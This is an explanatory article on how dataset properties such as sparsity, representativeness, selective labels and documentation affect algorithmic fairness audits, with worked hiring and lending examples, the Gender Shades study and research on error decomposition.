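# Dataset properties in algorithmic fairness audits: sparsity, representativeness and documentation

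## What does a fairness audit need from a dataset?

A fairness audit is a structured check of whether a system that, for example, screens job applicants, scores borrowers or predicts reoffending makes different decisions or errors for different groups of people. Members of each group usually share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability on which discrimination law or the audit focuses. Researchers argued over how to test for unfair selection in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Interest in the fairness of automated systems grew sharply from 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS and some academics disputed the analysis. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher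 (2025), in *Access Denied*, trace such disputes in large part to outside auditors' limited access.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 10,000 applications through an automated hiring screen, which passes 3,000 of them (30%) to a recruiter. The applicants are 6,000 men and 4,000 women. The 100 Black women over 50 form an intersectional subgroup (people who share values of two or more protected attributes). An auditor wants to know whether the screen treats these groups alike.

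### Who audits, and which records they can reach

The developer's own staff can run the audit, the company can hire an auditor, or an outsider such as a researcher or journalist can do it independently. Zaccour and colleagues call these first-, second- and third-party audits.

Developers have the model and its training data, but they often lack records of what happened to people afterwards, because whoever uses the system holds those. A hired auditor sees whatever the client has and agrees to share. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs, but the agency could not see the platform's matching logic and did not systematically collect data on what employers did with the shortlists it sent them.

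Outsiders have the hardest time, and Zaccour and colleagues sort their position into three levels:

- **Totals only.** The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021 using nothing but tables of past decisions by group. Those tables still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.
- **Individual records with the system's outputs.** ProPublica got its COMPAS data this way, through a public records request.
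- **Individual records without outputs.** The auditor has to rebuild the model from what is known of its design, and then audit the copy.

Auditors can also get data from the people a system affects. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay and pricing conducted without the company's consent, notes that people in the UK and EU have a legal right to request their own data from an organisation. Data gathered this way covers only the people who volunteer.

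Access to a model's internals matters less to some fairness audits than having more of its outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and simulated auditors who tried to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Giving the auditor more queries, up to 100 per estimate, cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's estimating tool was reasonably large. Access to the model's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal, Cen and Ho explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the main limit is how many of them the auditor has. These were toy models with five input features, and measuring this gap doesn't require true outcomes. An auditor who needs true outcomes cannot get them by querying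 the model.

### Three sets of people, and the order of work

The training data, the evaluation data and the target population can be three different sets of people. For the hiring screen, the training data might be five years of the firm's past recruits. The evaluation data, on which the audit measures the system, are the 10,000 applications. The target population is everyone who will apply while the screen is in service. Auditors prefer evaluation data that the system was not trained on, because a model can score better on its training records.

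Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, describe how to plan an audit. The auditor first defines the target population, then chooses the groups, the metric and the largest acceptable gap between groups. The auditor then draws a random sample from each group and records each person's group, the system's decision and, for some metrics, the true outcome. Finally, the auditor computes the metric for each group and tests whether the difference exceeds the acceptable gap. If the auditor cannot sample randomly from the target population, the conclusions hold only for the population actually sampled.

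The starting presumption in that test affects the result, especially when there is little data. Singh and colleagues have an external auditor presume that the gap is tolerable and look for evidence against this, while a developer's internal auditor might prefer to presume unfairness and look for evidence that the model is fair. With little data, the external auditor tends to make no finding against the system, while the internal auditor tends to lack the evidence to call it fair.

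### The metrics, on one set of counts

Suppose that all 10,000 applicants also took a reliable work test, so the auditor knows who truly qualifies. (Real employers almost never know this about the people they turned away.) In each sex, 40% qualify. This share is the base rate, the proportion of a group that truly has the outcome that the system predicts. Crossing the screen's decisions with the truth gives a confusion matrix for each group:

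| | Men, qualified | Men, not qualified | Women, qualified | Women, not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,740 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 960 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) |
| Rejected | 660 (false negatives) | 3,420 (true negatives) | 640 (false negatives) | 2,280 (true negatives) |
| Total | 2,400 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

Every metric below comes from these eight counts. TP, FP, FN and TN are the four cells of one group's matrix, and n is the size of the group.

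| Rate | Formula | Men | Women | People in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 32% | 27% | All applicants |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 72.5% | 60% | Those who truly qualify |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 5% | Those who do not qualify |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90.6% | 88.9% | Those the screen selected |

The **statistical parity difference** is one group's selection rate minus the other's. For women, it is 27% − 32% = −5 percentage points. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the difference is zero.

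The **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which for women here is 27% / 32% = 0.84. The usual threshold is four-fifths, or 0.80, from hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, roughly a selection practice that puts one group at a disadvantage (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). With men at 32%, women need a selection rate of at least 25.6%, or 1,024 selections, to meet the threshold. The screen selected 1,080 women, 56 more than the minimum.

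The agencies attached conditions about data to the rule. A gap beyond the threshold may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Galdón-Clavell therefore treats 0.80 as a benchmark, not a legal finding. The guidelines may not last, as the commission has sent the White House a proposal for review that would withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

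The definitions that involve true outcomes come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Ŷ = 1 for "selected", Y = 1 for "truly qualified" and A for the group. **Equal opportunity** holds when

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = women, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = men, Y = 1),

that is, when the true positive rates match. **Equalized odds** also requires the same equation for Y = 0, so that the false positive rates match too. The invented screen satisfies neither. Its false positive rates agree, but a qualified woman has a 60% chance of selection against 72.5% for a qualified man. At the men's rate, 1,160 qualified women would have got through instead of 960. The average odds difference, which Zaccour and colleagues use to sum up both error rates, is the mean of the two gaps: (−12.5 + 0) / 2 = −6.25 points. So a screen that passes the four-fifths test has still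 turned away 200 qualified women whom it would have selected at the men's rate.

A screen can also fail the four-fifths test while satisfying equalized odds. Suppose that 45% of the men and 30% of the women were truly qualified and that the screen made no mistakes. It would select exactly those shares, giving an impact ratio of 0.67, below the 0.8 the test requires. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it would rule out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. They add that a company could satisfy parity by selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. This objection depends on accurate outcome data, though. If past managers underrated women, the recorded 30% is a product of discrimination, and a metric computed on the assumption that it is correct will not detect that.

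### Different metrics, different records

An auditor can calculate selection rates from two columns, the decision and the group, using every applicant. A true positive rate also requires the true outcome and includes only applicants who qualify. If the 40% base rate held for the 100 Black women over 50, their true positive rate would be based on about 40 people and their false positive rate on the other 60. In a 10% sample of the applications, their true positive rate would be based on about four. In an example using US census survey data, Singh and colleagues found that auditing true positive rates required around 1.6 times as many records as auditing demographic parity.

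Unlike the true positive rate, precision depends only on the people the screen selected. An employer can observe their later work, so it can measure precision even where it cannot measure true positive rates. But precision leaves out the 640 qualified women the screen rejected, so it appears nearly equal in the invented case (88.9% against 90.6%).

The Barcelona audit had data on decisions and, for most records, candidates' sex, but none on their qualifications or on outcomes after the shortlist. It could therefore only compare selection rates. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hired ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. For vacancies with mid-range salaries, though, Galdón-Clavell found shortlisting rates of 7.43% for women and 9.45% for men, an impact ratio of 0.786. Without data on qualifications, the audit could not determine whether equally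 qualified women fared worse than men.

Three columns, for decision, group and outcome, are in principle enough for all the metrics above. Hardt and colleagues call such metrics "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of these three variables. Outsiders can therefore work from totals, as the Dutch institute did. However, the same counts can arise from quite different causes, which no oblivious test can tell apart. Totals also prevent an auditor from regrouping people, for instance to look at older women separately. Where nobody has recorded the decisions, the auditor must query the model with each person's full set of inputs, and Zaccour and colleagues found that the absence of a single important input can mislead the audit.

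Hardt and colleagues also assume that the joint statistics are known exactly. They argue that eight numbers are easy to estimate very accurately when the two groups are roughly balanced. This is reasonable for 6,000 men and 4,000 women, but much less so for the four qualified women in the sample above.

### Properties of a dataset that can mislead an audit

| Property | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
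| Group counts | With few records, a group's rates swing by chance, which can hide a real disparity or suggest a false one. |
| Match to the target population | A gap among last year's applicants may not hold among next year's. |
| Base rates | Groups that truly qualify at different rates get different selection rates even from an error-free screen. |
| Label quality | If the recorded outcomes are biased, a screen that copies the bias looks accurate. |
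| Proxies | A postcode or a school can reveal someone's group, so deleting the group column does not stop a system from using it. |
| Missing group labels | People without a recorded group drop out of every comparison, and they may differ from those who remain. |
| Processing history | Earlier filtering or merging may have removed the very people whom the system treats worst. |

In practice, these problems occur together. In the Barcelona records, 24% of entries lacked gender and only 285 came from non-binary candidates. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, were missing entirely. Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether they had never registered, whether searches or employers' requirements had excluded them, or whether someone had removed them during data cleaning.

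### Senses of "sparsity"

In a fairness audit, sparsity means that a subgroup, or the part of it that a metric uses, has too few records for a reliable estimate. The 40 qualified Black women over 50 are a sparse group in this sense, even though the dataset holds 10,000 people. Other authors use "sparsity" to mean quite different things.

**Sparse features** are mostly empty or zero. If a dataset of job applications has a column for each of 5,000 possible skills and a candidate ticks ten, the other 4,990 cells in that row are blank. This may make a model harder to train, but an auditor who already has each candidate's decision, group and outcome can ignore it.

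**Documentation sparsity** occurs when relevant information about a dataset exists but does not reach the people who want it. The term comes from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), which surveys the datasets used in more than 500 articles on fair machine learning and gives the popular German Credit dataset as an example. The survey calls poor documentation of a single dataset "opacity".

**Sparsity indices** measure inequality. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) applies them to a list of each group's results, such as selection rates, and treats a higher index as less fair. One of these is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For selection rates of 0.32 and 0.27 it is about 0.04, where 0 means equal rates and 0.5 is the maximum for two groups. The formula does not include the number of records,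 so these rates give the same index for 10,000 applicants as for ten million.

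## What makes a dataset representative?

A representative dataset is one that can stand for a larger set of people, as a sample of voters stands for an electorate. People disagree about what the sample must have in common with the larger set. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted through uses of the phrase "representative sample" in a series of papers that began in 1979, and they found six meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, revisit the list. Applied to the hiring screen's 10,000 applications, the meanings are:

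| Sense | What "these applications are representative" would mean |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The speaker asks for trust and gives no reason. |
| No selective forces | Nothing pushed particular kinds of applicant into or out of the data. |
| Miniature | Each group has the same share of the data as of all applicants. |
| Typical case | The applications resemble an average or ideal applicant. |
| Coverage | Every relevant kind of applicant appears. |
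| Method | The word is shorthand for a sampling procedure that the author goes on to describe. |

These senses can conflict. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes how the search for a typical case led researchers to exclude people. For *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Helen and Robert Lynd wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, yet they chose one with few Black and foreign-born residents. They asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, and left the Black children's answers out of the results. The book became a bestseller that many readers took as a portrait of America.

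Machine-learning researchers usually mean coverage when they call a dataset representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a 2021 track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They found the coverage sense in 61% of the papers, the miniature sense in 14% and an unsupported claim of representativeness in 9% (a paper could use several). They advise dataset creators to name the measurable property they aimed for. Chasalow and Levy likewise conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone".

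Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) argue in *Representation in AI Evaluations* that anyone who claims a dataset is representative should say what and whom it represents. Their example is a system for detecting hate speech in Portuguese anywhere in the world. A random sample of Portuguese posts would come mostly from Brazil and reveal little about errors on posts from Mozambique, so the test needs posts from each community of speakers. It also needs the expressions each community uses, since *bicha*, for example, means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. If Portugal had ten times as many hateful expressions as Brazil, Bergman and colleagues might want ten times as many hateful examples from Portugal, despite its much smaller population. They call this subject-domain representation. Counting people does not ensure it, because an audit of the hiring screen could include 500 deaf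 applicants and still miss how the screen treats other deaf people if all 500 had attended the same college.

The miniature and coverage senses of representativeness matter most for a fairness audit. To estimate an overall figure, such as the selection rate for all applicants, auditors need a miniature, meaning a dataset with the same proportions as the target population. Comparing groups requires coverage, which means having enough records from each group, whatever its share of the population.

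### Measuring a proportional copy

The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed in the 1890s that governments could study a country through an "approximate miniature" of it. Critics objected that calculation could not replace observation. *Sample representation in the social sciences* notes that Kiær answered with empirical results because no theory yet justified the method.

Later statisticians debated whether to select people at random or to pick them so that the sample matched known shares of the population. Random selection gives the right shares only on average. Suppose 0.5% of the people who will apply through the hiring screen are deaf. Random samples of 10,000 would contain 50 deaf people on average, but about one in twenty would contain fewer than 36 or more than 64. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population into groups and drawing a set number at random from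 each, so that the sample contains exactly 50 deaf people. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper helped establish this approach. Chasalow and Levy point out that Neyman applied "representative" to the method of sampling, since any single sample might differ from the population by chance.

An auditor who did not draw the sample can still compare its group shares with those in a census or a full list of applicants. A simple measure of the distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a sample is 5% deaf and the population is 0.5% deaf, the shares differ by 4.5 points for deaf people and 4.5 for hearing people, so the distance is 4.5 points, meaning that 4.5% of the sample would have to change group for the shares to match. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use a more general measure, the earth mover's distance, which is the work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both were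 piles of soil. For a quantity such as age, moving a record by 20 years counts for more than moving it by two.

A sample can match the population on sex and age and still badly misrepresent it on disability. Matching on more attributes at once splits the data into smaller cells, and no sample matches on everything. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress representing all of humanity and finds that only the whole world would be enough.

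The two aims conflict in real data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard drew samples of about 31,000 people from US census survey data on California. One matched the population's mix of age, sex and race, while another favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. They did not use hours worked per week to design the first sample, yet its distribution of hours differed from the population's by an earth mover's distance of only 0.07 hours, against 3.7 for the second. The second was more varied by race, with an entropy of 1.82 against 1.18, where zero means everyone belongs to one group and about 2.2 means nine groups are equal in size. Models trained on the two samples also differed in accuracy and fairness.

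### Measuring coverage

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, call a combination of attributes covered if the number of records that match it reaches a minimum that the user sets. They mention a rule of thumb of about 30, and a survey researcher's recommendation of 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. An auditor who needs a true positive rate should apply the threshold to qualified applicants only. If 40% of a group of 30 qualify, the group meets a threshold of 30, but only 12 of its members count towards that rate.

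Survey researchers use "coverage" differently, to mean whether the list from which they draw a sample includes the whole target population. The *Representation* section of *Bit by Bit*, an online textbook on social research, gives the example of the *Literary Digest* poll for the 1936 US presidential election. The target population was voters, but the magazine built its list mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. During the Depression, these over-represented wealthier Americans, who were more likely to support the losing candidate, Alf Landon.

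Single attributes are easy to check, but a dataset with many women and many deaf people may still have almost no deaf women. Asudeh and colleagues tested their method on the records of 6,889 people in the COMPAS data, described by sex (2 values), age band (4), race (4) and marital status (7). A combination can leave any attribute unspecified, so each attribute has one extra option. This gives 3 × 5 × 5 × 8 = 600 combinations, from "everyone" to fully specified groups such as "single Black men aged 20 to 39".

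The search starts with everyone in the dataset and adds one attribute at a time. A group can never have more records than a broader group that contains it, so once a combination falls below the threshold, the search can skip every narrower group within it. With a threshold of 10, "Hispanic" and "widowed" each have enough records, but only two people are both. The search therefore reports widowed Hispanic people as a gap and does not list widowed Hispanic women or widowed Hispanic people over 60. Such a gap is called a maximal uncovered pattern, meaning a combination below the threshold for which every broader combination meets it. Each individual attribute value in the COMPAS data met the threshold, but the search found 65 of these gaps, 19 of them in combinations of just two attributes.

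This top-down search is slow when most combinations pass, while a bottom-up search, which starts from the narrowest groups and adds their counts together, is slow when most fail. Asudeh and colleagues therefore also built an algorithm that searches downward until it finds a failing combination, moves up to the broadest failing combination that contains it, and rules out everything above and below that one.

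The number of gaps can still be unmanageable. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50 had several thousand gaps, though fewer than forty involved just two attributes. Someone who knows the subject has to rule out impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, and decide how fine a breakdown matters. If the data's owner can collect more records, one new record may help fill several gaps. Finding the smallest set of additions is computationally hard, so the method repeatedly picks the profile that fills the most remaining gaps.

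### Fifty people or five hundred

Suppose that the hiring screen selects 30% of hearing applicants and 18% of deaf applicants. The auditor can draw a proportional sample of 10,000, with 50 deaf people, or can deliberately include 500 deaf people and cut the hearing group to make room:

| | Proportional sample | Sample with 500 deaf people |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf applicants (selected) | 50 (9) | 500 (90) |
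| Hearing applicants (selected) | 9,950 (2,985) | 9,500 (2,850) |
| Overall selection rate | 29.94% | 29.40% |
| Overall rate after weighting | 29.94% | 29.94% |

The larger deaf sample gives a much steadier estimate of the deaf selection rate, but it also pulls the overall rate down, because deaf people make up 5% of the sample and only 0.5% of the population. Weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample corrects this. The weights are 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 for deaf applicants and 99.5 / 95 ≈ 1.047 for hearing ones. Adding up the weights of the selected applicants gives 90 × 0.1 + 2,850 × 1.047 ≈ 2,994 selections out of 10,000, or 29.94%.

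The error was small because the auditor oversampled only one group. If the auditor did the same for ten such groups, each 0.5% of the population with an 18% selection rate, they would make up half the sample, and the unweighted overall rate would be 24% instead of the true 29.4%. Weighting would correct this too, but the overall rate would be only about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 5,500.

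Comparing the groups doesn't require weights, because everyone in a group has the same weight and the rates stay at 18% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.6. An audit that aims mainly to compare groups can therefore favour coverage and lose little, as long as it records the population shares needed to calculate the overall figures later. Large surveys often do this. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a US survey that included extra Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the results to match the population.

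Bergman and colleagues note that giving a small group more weight does not capture the variation within it any better, because weighting in effect copies the same people.

### Whose shares should the data match?

A dataset can be proportionally representative only of a particular population, and the auditor has to choose which one. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a city's adults, 12% of a lender's applicants and 8% of those it approves. A dataset with a 12% minority share matches the applicants, but that share is 8 percentage points too low for the city's adults and 4 points too high for approved applicants.

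The right target population depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Data on applicants can show whether the lender's model treats the people it scores alike, but the auditor needs data on residents to find out whether advertising or past refusals keep people from applying at all. In the Barcelona hiring audit, the city's workers aged 55 and over were missing from the recorded candidates. An auditor who took those candidates as the target population could not have noticed this.

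Bergman and colleagues warn against confusing the people a system affects with its users. The user of a face recognition system may be a police officer, but the evaluation data should represent the people whose faces the system will process.

The choice also involves time, because the data describe the past and the system will act on people in the future. Chasalow and Levy recount how, in the 1880s, US life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers pointed to higher Black death rates in sources such as the 1870 census. Their opponents replied that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. A more accurate sample would not have resolved either objection. Google's *Address "Fairness"*, a guide to documenting datasets, similarly notes that a dataset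 can be biased because it accurately represents a biased population.

### When only approved people have outcomes

Lenders and parole boards, like employers, often learn the true outcome only for people who got a favourable decision. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 700 in each group would repay. Loan officers made the past decisions and set a higher bar for group B. They approved 800 people from group A, of whom 600 repaid, and 400 from group B, of whom 360 repaid. An auditor now tests a new model on the same applicants:

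| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Officers approved them, and they repaid | 600 | 360 |
| New model approves 90% of these | 540 | 324 |
| Officers refused them, so no outcome exists | 100 | 340 |
| New model approves 50% of these | 50 | 170 |
| True positive rate in the lender's records | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate among all who would repay | 84% | 71% |

The new model appears to satisfy equal opportunity in the records, but the real gap is nearly 14 points. The model treats both groups alike within each row, but it does badly on good applicants whom the officers refused, and group B has more than three times as many of them. The recorded repayment rates are also misleading, at 75% for group A and 90% for group B, because 70% of applicants in each group would repay.

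Collecting more records of the same kind or weighting them to restore each group's share would not help, because the refused applicants have no repayment outcomes. An auditor can give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones, but this works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the officers' decisions and repayment. A lender can get better evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accepting the losses. Without such evidence, the auditor should report the true positive rate as a finding about approved applicants only.

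### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit that built its own dataset to cover groups that were scarce in existing ones. It tested commercial software that labels a photographed face as male or female, and began by examining the benchmarks that researchers used to test face analysis. Labeled Faces in the Wild consisted of celebrity faces, an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A face recognition system had recently scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or sex. IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, had 500 people, of whom 79.6% were lighter-skinned and only 4.4% (22 people) were darker-skinned women. Adience was 86.2% lighter-skinned.

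Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because women held a large share of seats there and because skin tones differ widely between the two regions. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the audit treated types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. The audit found these error rates, the share of faces that each company's software labelled with the wrong sex:

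| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The mix of people in a benchmark strongly affects the overall error rate. If Microsoft's error rate within each group had stayed the same on IJB-A, where 59.4% of the people are lighter-skinned men, its overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

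The new benchmark does not represent the population of any country or the customers of any company. Its skin types also correlate strongly with continent, as about 97% of its darker-skinned people sit in African parliaments and 87% of its lighter-skinned people in European ones. Differences in photography between the parliaments could therefore have caused some of the gap in error rates. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent photographs and members of both skin types. Darker-skinned women again fared worst, with error rates from 23.8% to 36.0%. Because the benchmark's photographs are posed, well-lit portraits, Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

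Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the audit on the software available in 2018. The three companies from the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates as high as 31% for darker-skinned women. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, this does not prove that the first audit caused the improvements, though it shows that improvement was possible. *Saving Face* (2020) found a similar pattern when it tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Clarifai, the only one whose sex classification nobody had publicly audited before, had notably larger gaps between groups on that task. This suggests that companies fixed what auditors measured, so the choice of people in an audit dataset may also influence whom companies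 improve their software for.

### Being counted and having a say

A dataset can include people in the right numbers and still give them no control over its use. Chasalow and Levy trace this concern to US crop statistics. From the 1860s, the Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer farmers, chosen for their judgement, who reported on the crops around them and built long relationships with the department. Their estimates proved inaccurate in the 1920s, and the department eventually turned to random samples. These samples were more inclusive, but farmers lost their role as spokespeople and became data points for government planners.

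A company that learns its face dataset has too few photographs of darker-skinned women might respond by collecting more, which could mean more surveillance of people who never wanted the technology. A 2019 workshop on these issues was titled "Please Don't Include Us". Chasalow and Levy add that the word "representative" can give a system undeserved legitimacy and draw attention away from whether anyone should use the system at all.

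People left out of a dataset can still be subject to the systems tested on it. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that groups who barely appear in benchmarks can still be frequent targets of face recognition. At least 117 million Americans were in police face recognition networks, and an investigation across 100 police departments found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face searches. If test data leave these groups out, nobody measures how often the software makes errors on them. Bergman and colleagues value representative test data because it exposes failures before they reach people. An audit also usually needs data from far fewer people than training a model does. The Gender Shades benchmark used photographs of 1,270 public officials, which their governments had already published.

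This is a strong argument for including people in tests of systems they already face, but it doesn't settle whether those systems should be used. Bergman and colleagues accept that a community may not want to be better represented, and that some traits are too risky to record. Even if a police face search made equally few errors for every group, the people in its database would still not have agreed to be there.

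## Which dataset properties lead to unequal results?

When a system works worse for one group, a common explanation is that the group was underrepresented in the training data, meaning its share there was smaller than in the target population. The Gender Shades audit encouraged this view. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues note in *Representation Matters* (2021) that companies responded to the audit by collecting more data to reduce the errors it had exposed. This section covers training data. Having too few records in the evaluation data is a separate problem, which limits what an auditor can measure.

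### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, asked what would happen if someone trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. They split a group's average error into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. Two job applicants with identical records may perform differently.
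- **Bias**, in this statistical sense, is error that comes from the form of the model. A straight line fits a curved relationship badly however many points it has.
- **Variance** is error that comes from the luck of the particular training sample.

Write N, B and V for the three parts and 0 and 1 for the groups. Then

error of group 0 = N₀ + B₀ + V₀, and

gap between the groups = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

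(For yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, because an unusual training sample can make a model right by accident where it is normally wrong.)

Of bias, variance and noise, only variance shrinks as the training data grow. Suppose that a model makes errors on 10% of group A and 15% of group B. More records from group B can remove the extra 5 percentage points if they come from variance, but not if they come from noise. To close a gap caused by noise, the developer has to find new features that predict group B's outcomes better or make the model worse for group A.

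Chen and colleagues trained models on Adult, a dataset of 32,561 US census records from 1994, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. From fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' salaries better for men, in which case more detailed job categories might help.

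Group size was a poor guide to accuracy in their second case, predicting deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients. White patients made up 71% of the data, but Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%, had the lowest error.

An auditor can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate because both depend on the best possible predictor, which is usually unknown (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023). Chen and colleagues set aside bias in the recorded outcomes, so their method treats those labels as correct.

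### A group's own records and everyone else's

A model can learn about a group from its members, but also from other people. Rolf and colleagues capture this by making a group's error depend on two counts, the group's own records (n_g) and all records (n):

error of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term covers what the model can learn only from data on the group itself, and the second covers what it can learn from data on any group. The powers p and q determine how fast each term shrinks. δ_g is the error that no amount of data removes, and it corresponds to the noise and bias in Chen and colleagues' account.

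In an invented example, two groups have σ² = 2, τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5 and a floor of 5%. The smaller group makes up 4% of the population and has 400 of the 10,000 training records.

| Training data | Small group's error | Large group's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 small-group and 9,600 large-group records | 16.0% | 8.0% | 8.0 points |
| Add 1,200 small-group records | 10.9% | 8.0% | 3.0 points |
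| Add 1,200 large-group records | 15.9% | 7.9% | 8.1 points |
| Add 30,000 large-group records | 15.5% | 6.5% | 9.0 points |

Quadrupling the dataset by adding people from the large group lowers the error for both groups but widens the gap between them. If σ² were zero, the error would depend only on the total number of people and would be the same for both groups.

Rolf and colleagues also derive the mix that minimizes average error over the whole population. If γ_g is a group's share of the population, its best share of the training data is

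(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all groups.

In the example this gives the small group 10.7% of the records, compared with its 4% share of the population. The first records from a group reduce its error more than later ones do, so even a developer who cares only about average error should oversample small groups when the groups are otherwise alike. At 10,000 records, the change would cut the small group's error from 16.0% to 12.1%. The average would fall only from 8.4% to 8.3%, so an auditor who looks only at the average would hardly notice the difference.

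Rolf and colleagues tested the formula by training models on subsets of five datasets, varying both the mix of groups and the total number of records. With photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on the number of records from that group. In the three datasets without images (census incomes, online courses and book reviews), the total number of records had a larger coefficient than the group's own number for every group.

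The fitted curves are unreliable for planning. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, this mix gave the worse-off genre a lower error than equal shares or population shares did. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a 40,000-review set ranged from almost zero to 82%.

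### Removing people and changing their labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested the common explanation by deliberately damaging the training data in five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. To create underrepresentation, they removed 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group. To create label bias, meaning that errors in the recorded outcomes differ between groups, they relabelled the same percentages of that group's positive cases as negative. They left the test data undamaged and did not give the models the protected attribute as a feature.

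The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The tabular results are for logistic regression, a simple standard model, and the image results are for neural networks. "Positive" means an outcome that benefits the person, such as a high income, or, in the medical images, a condition the model should detect.

| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Proxy strength |
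|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Community crime rates, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
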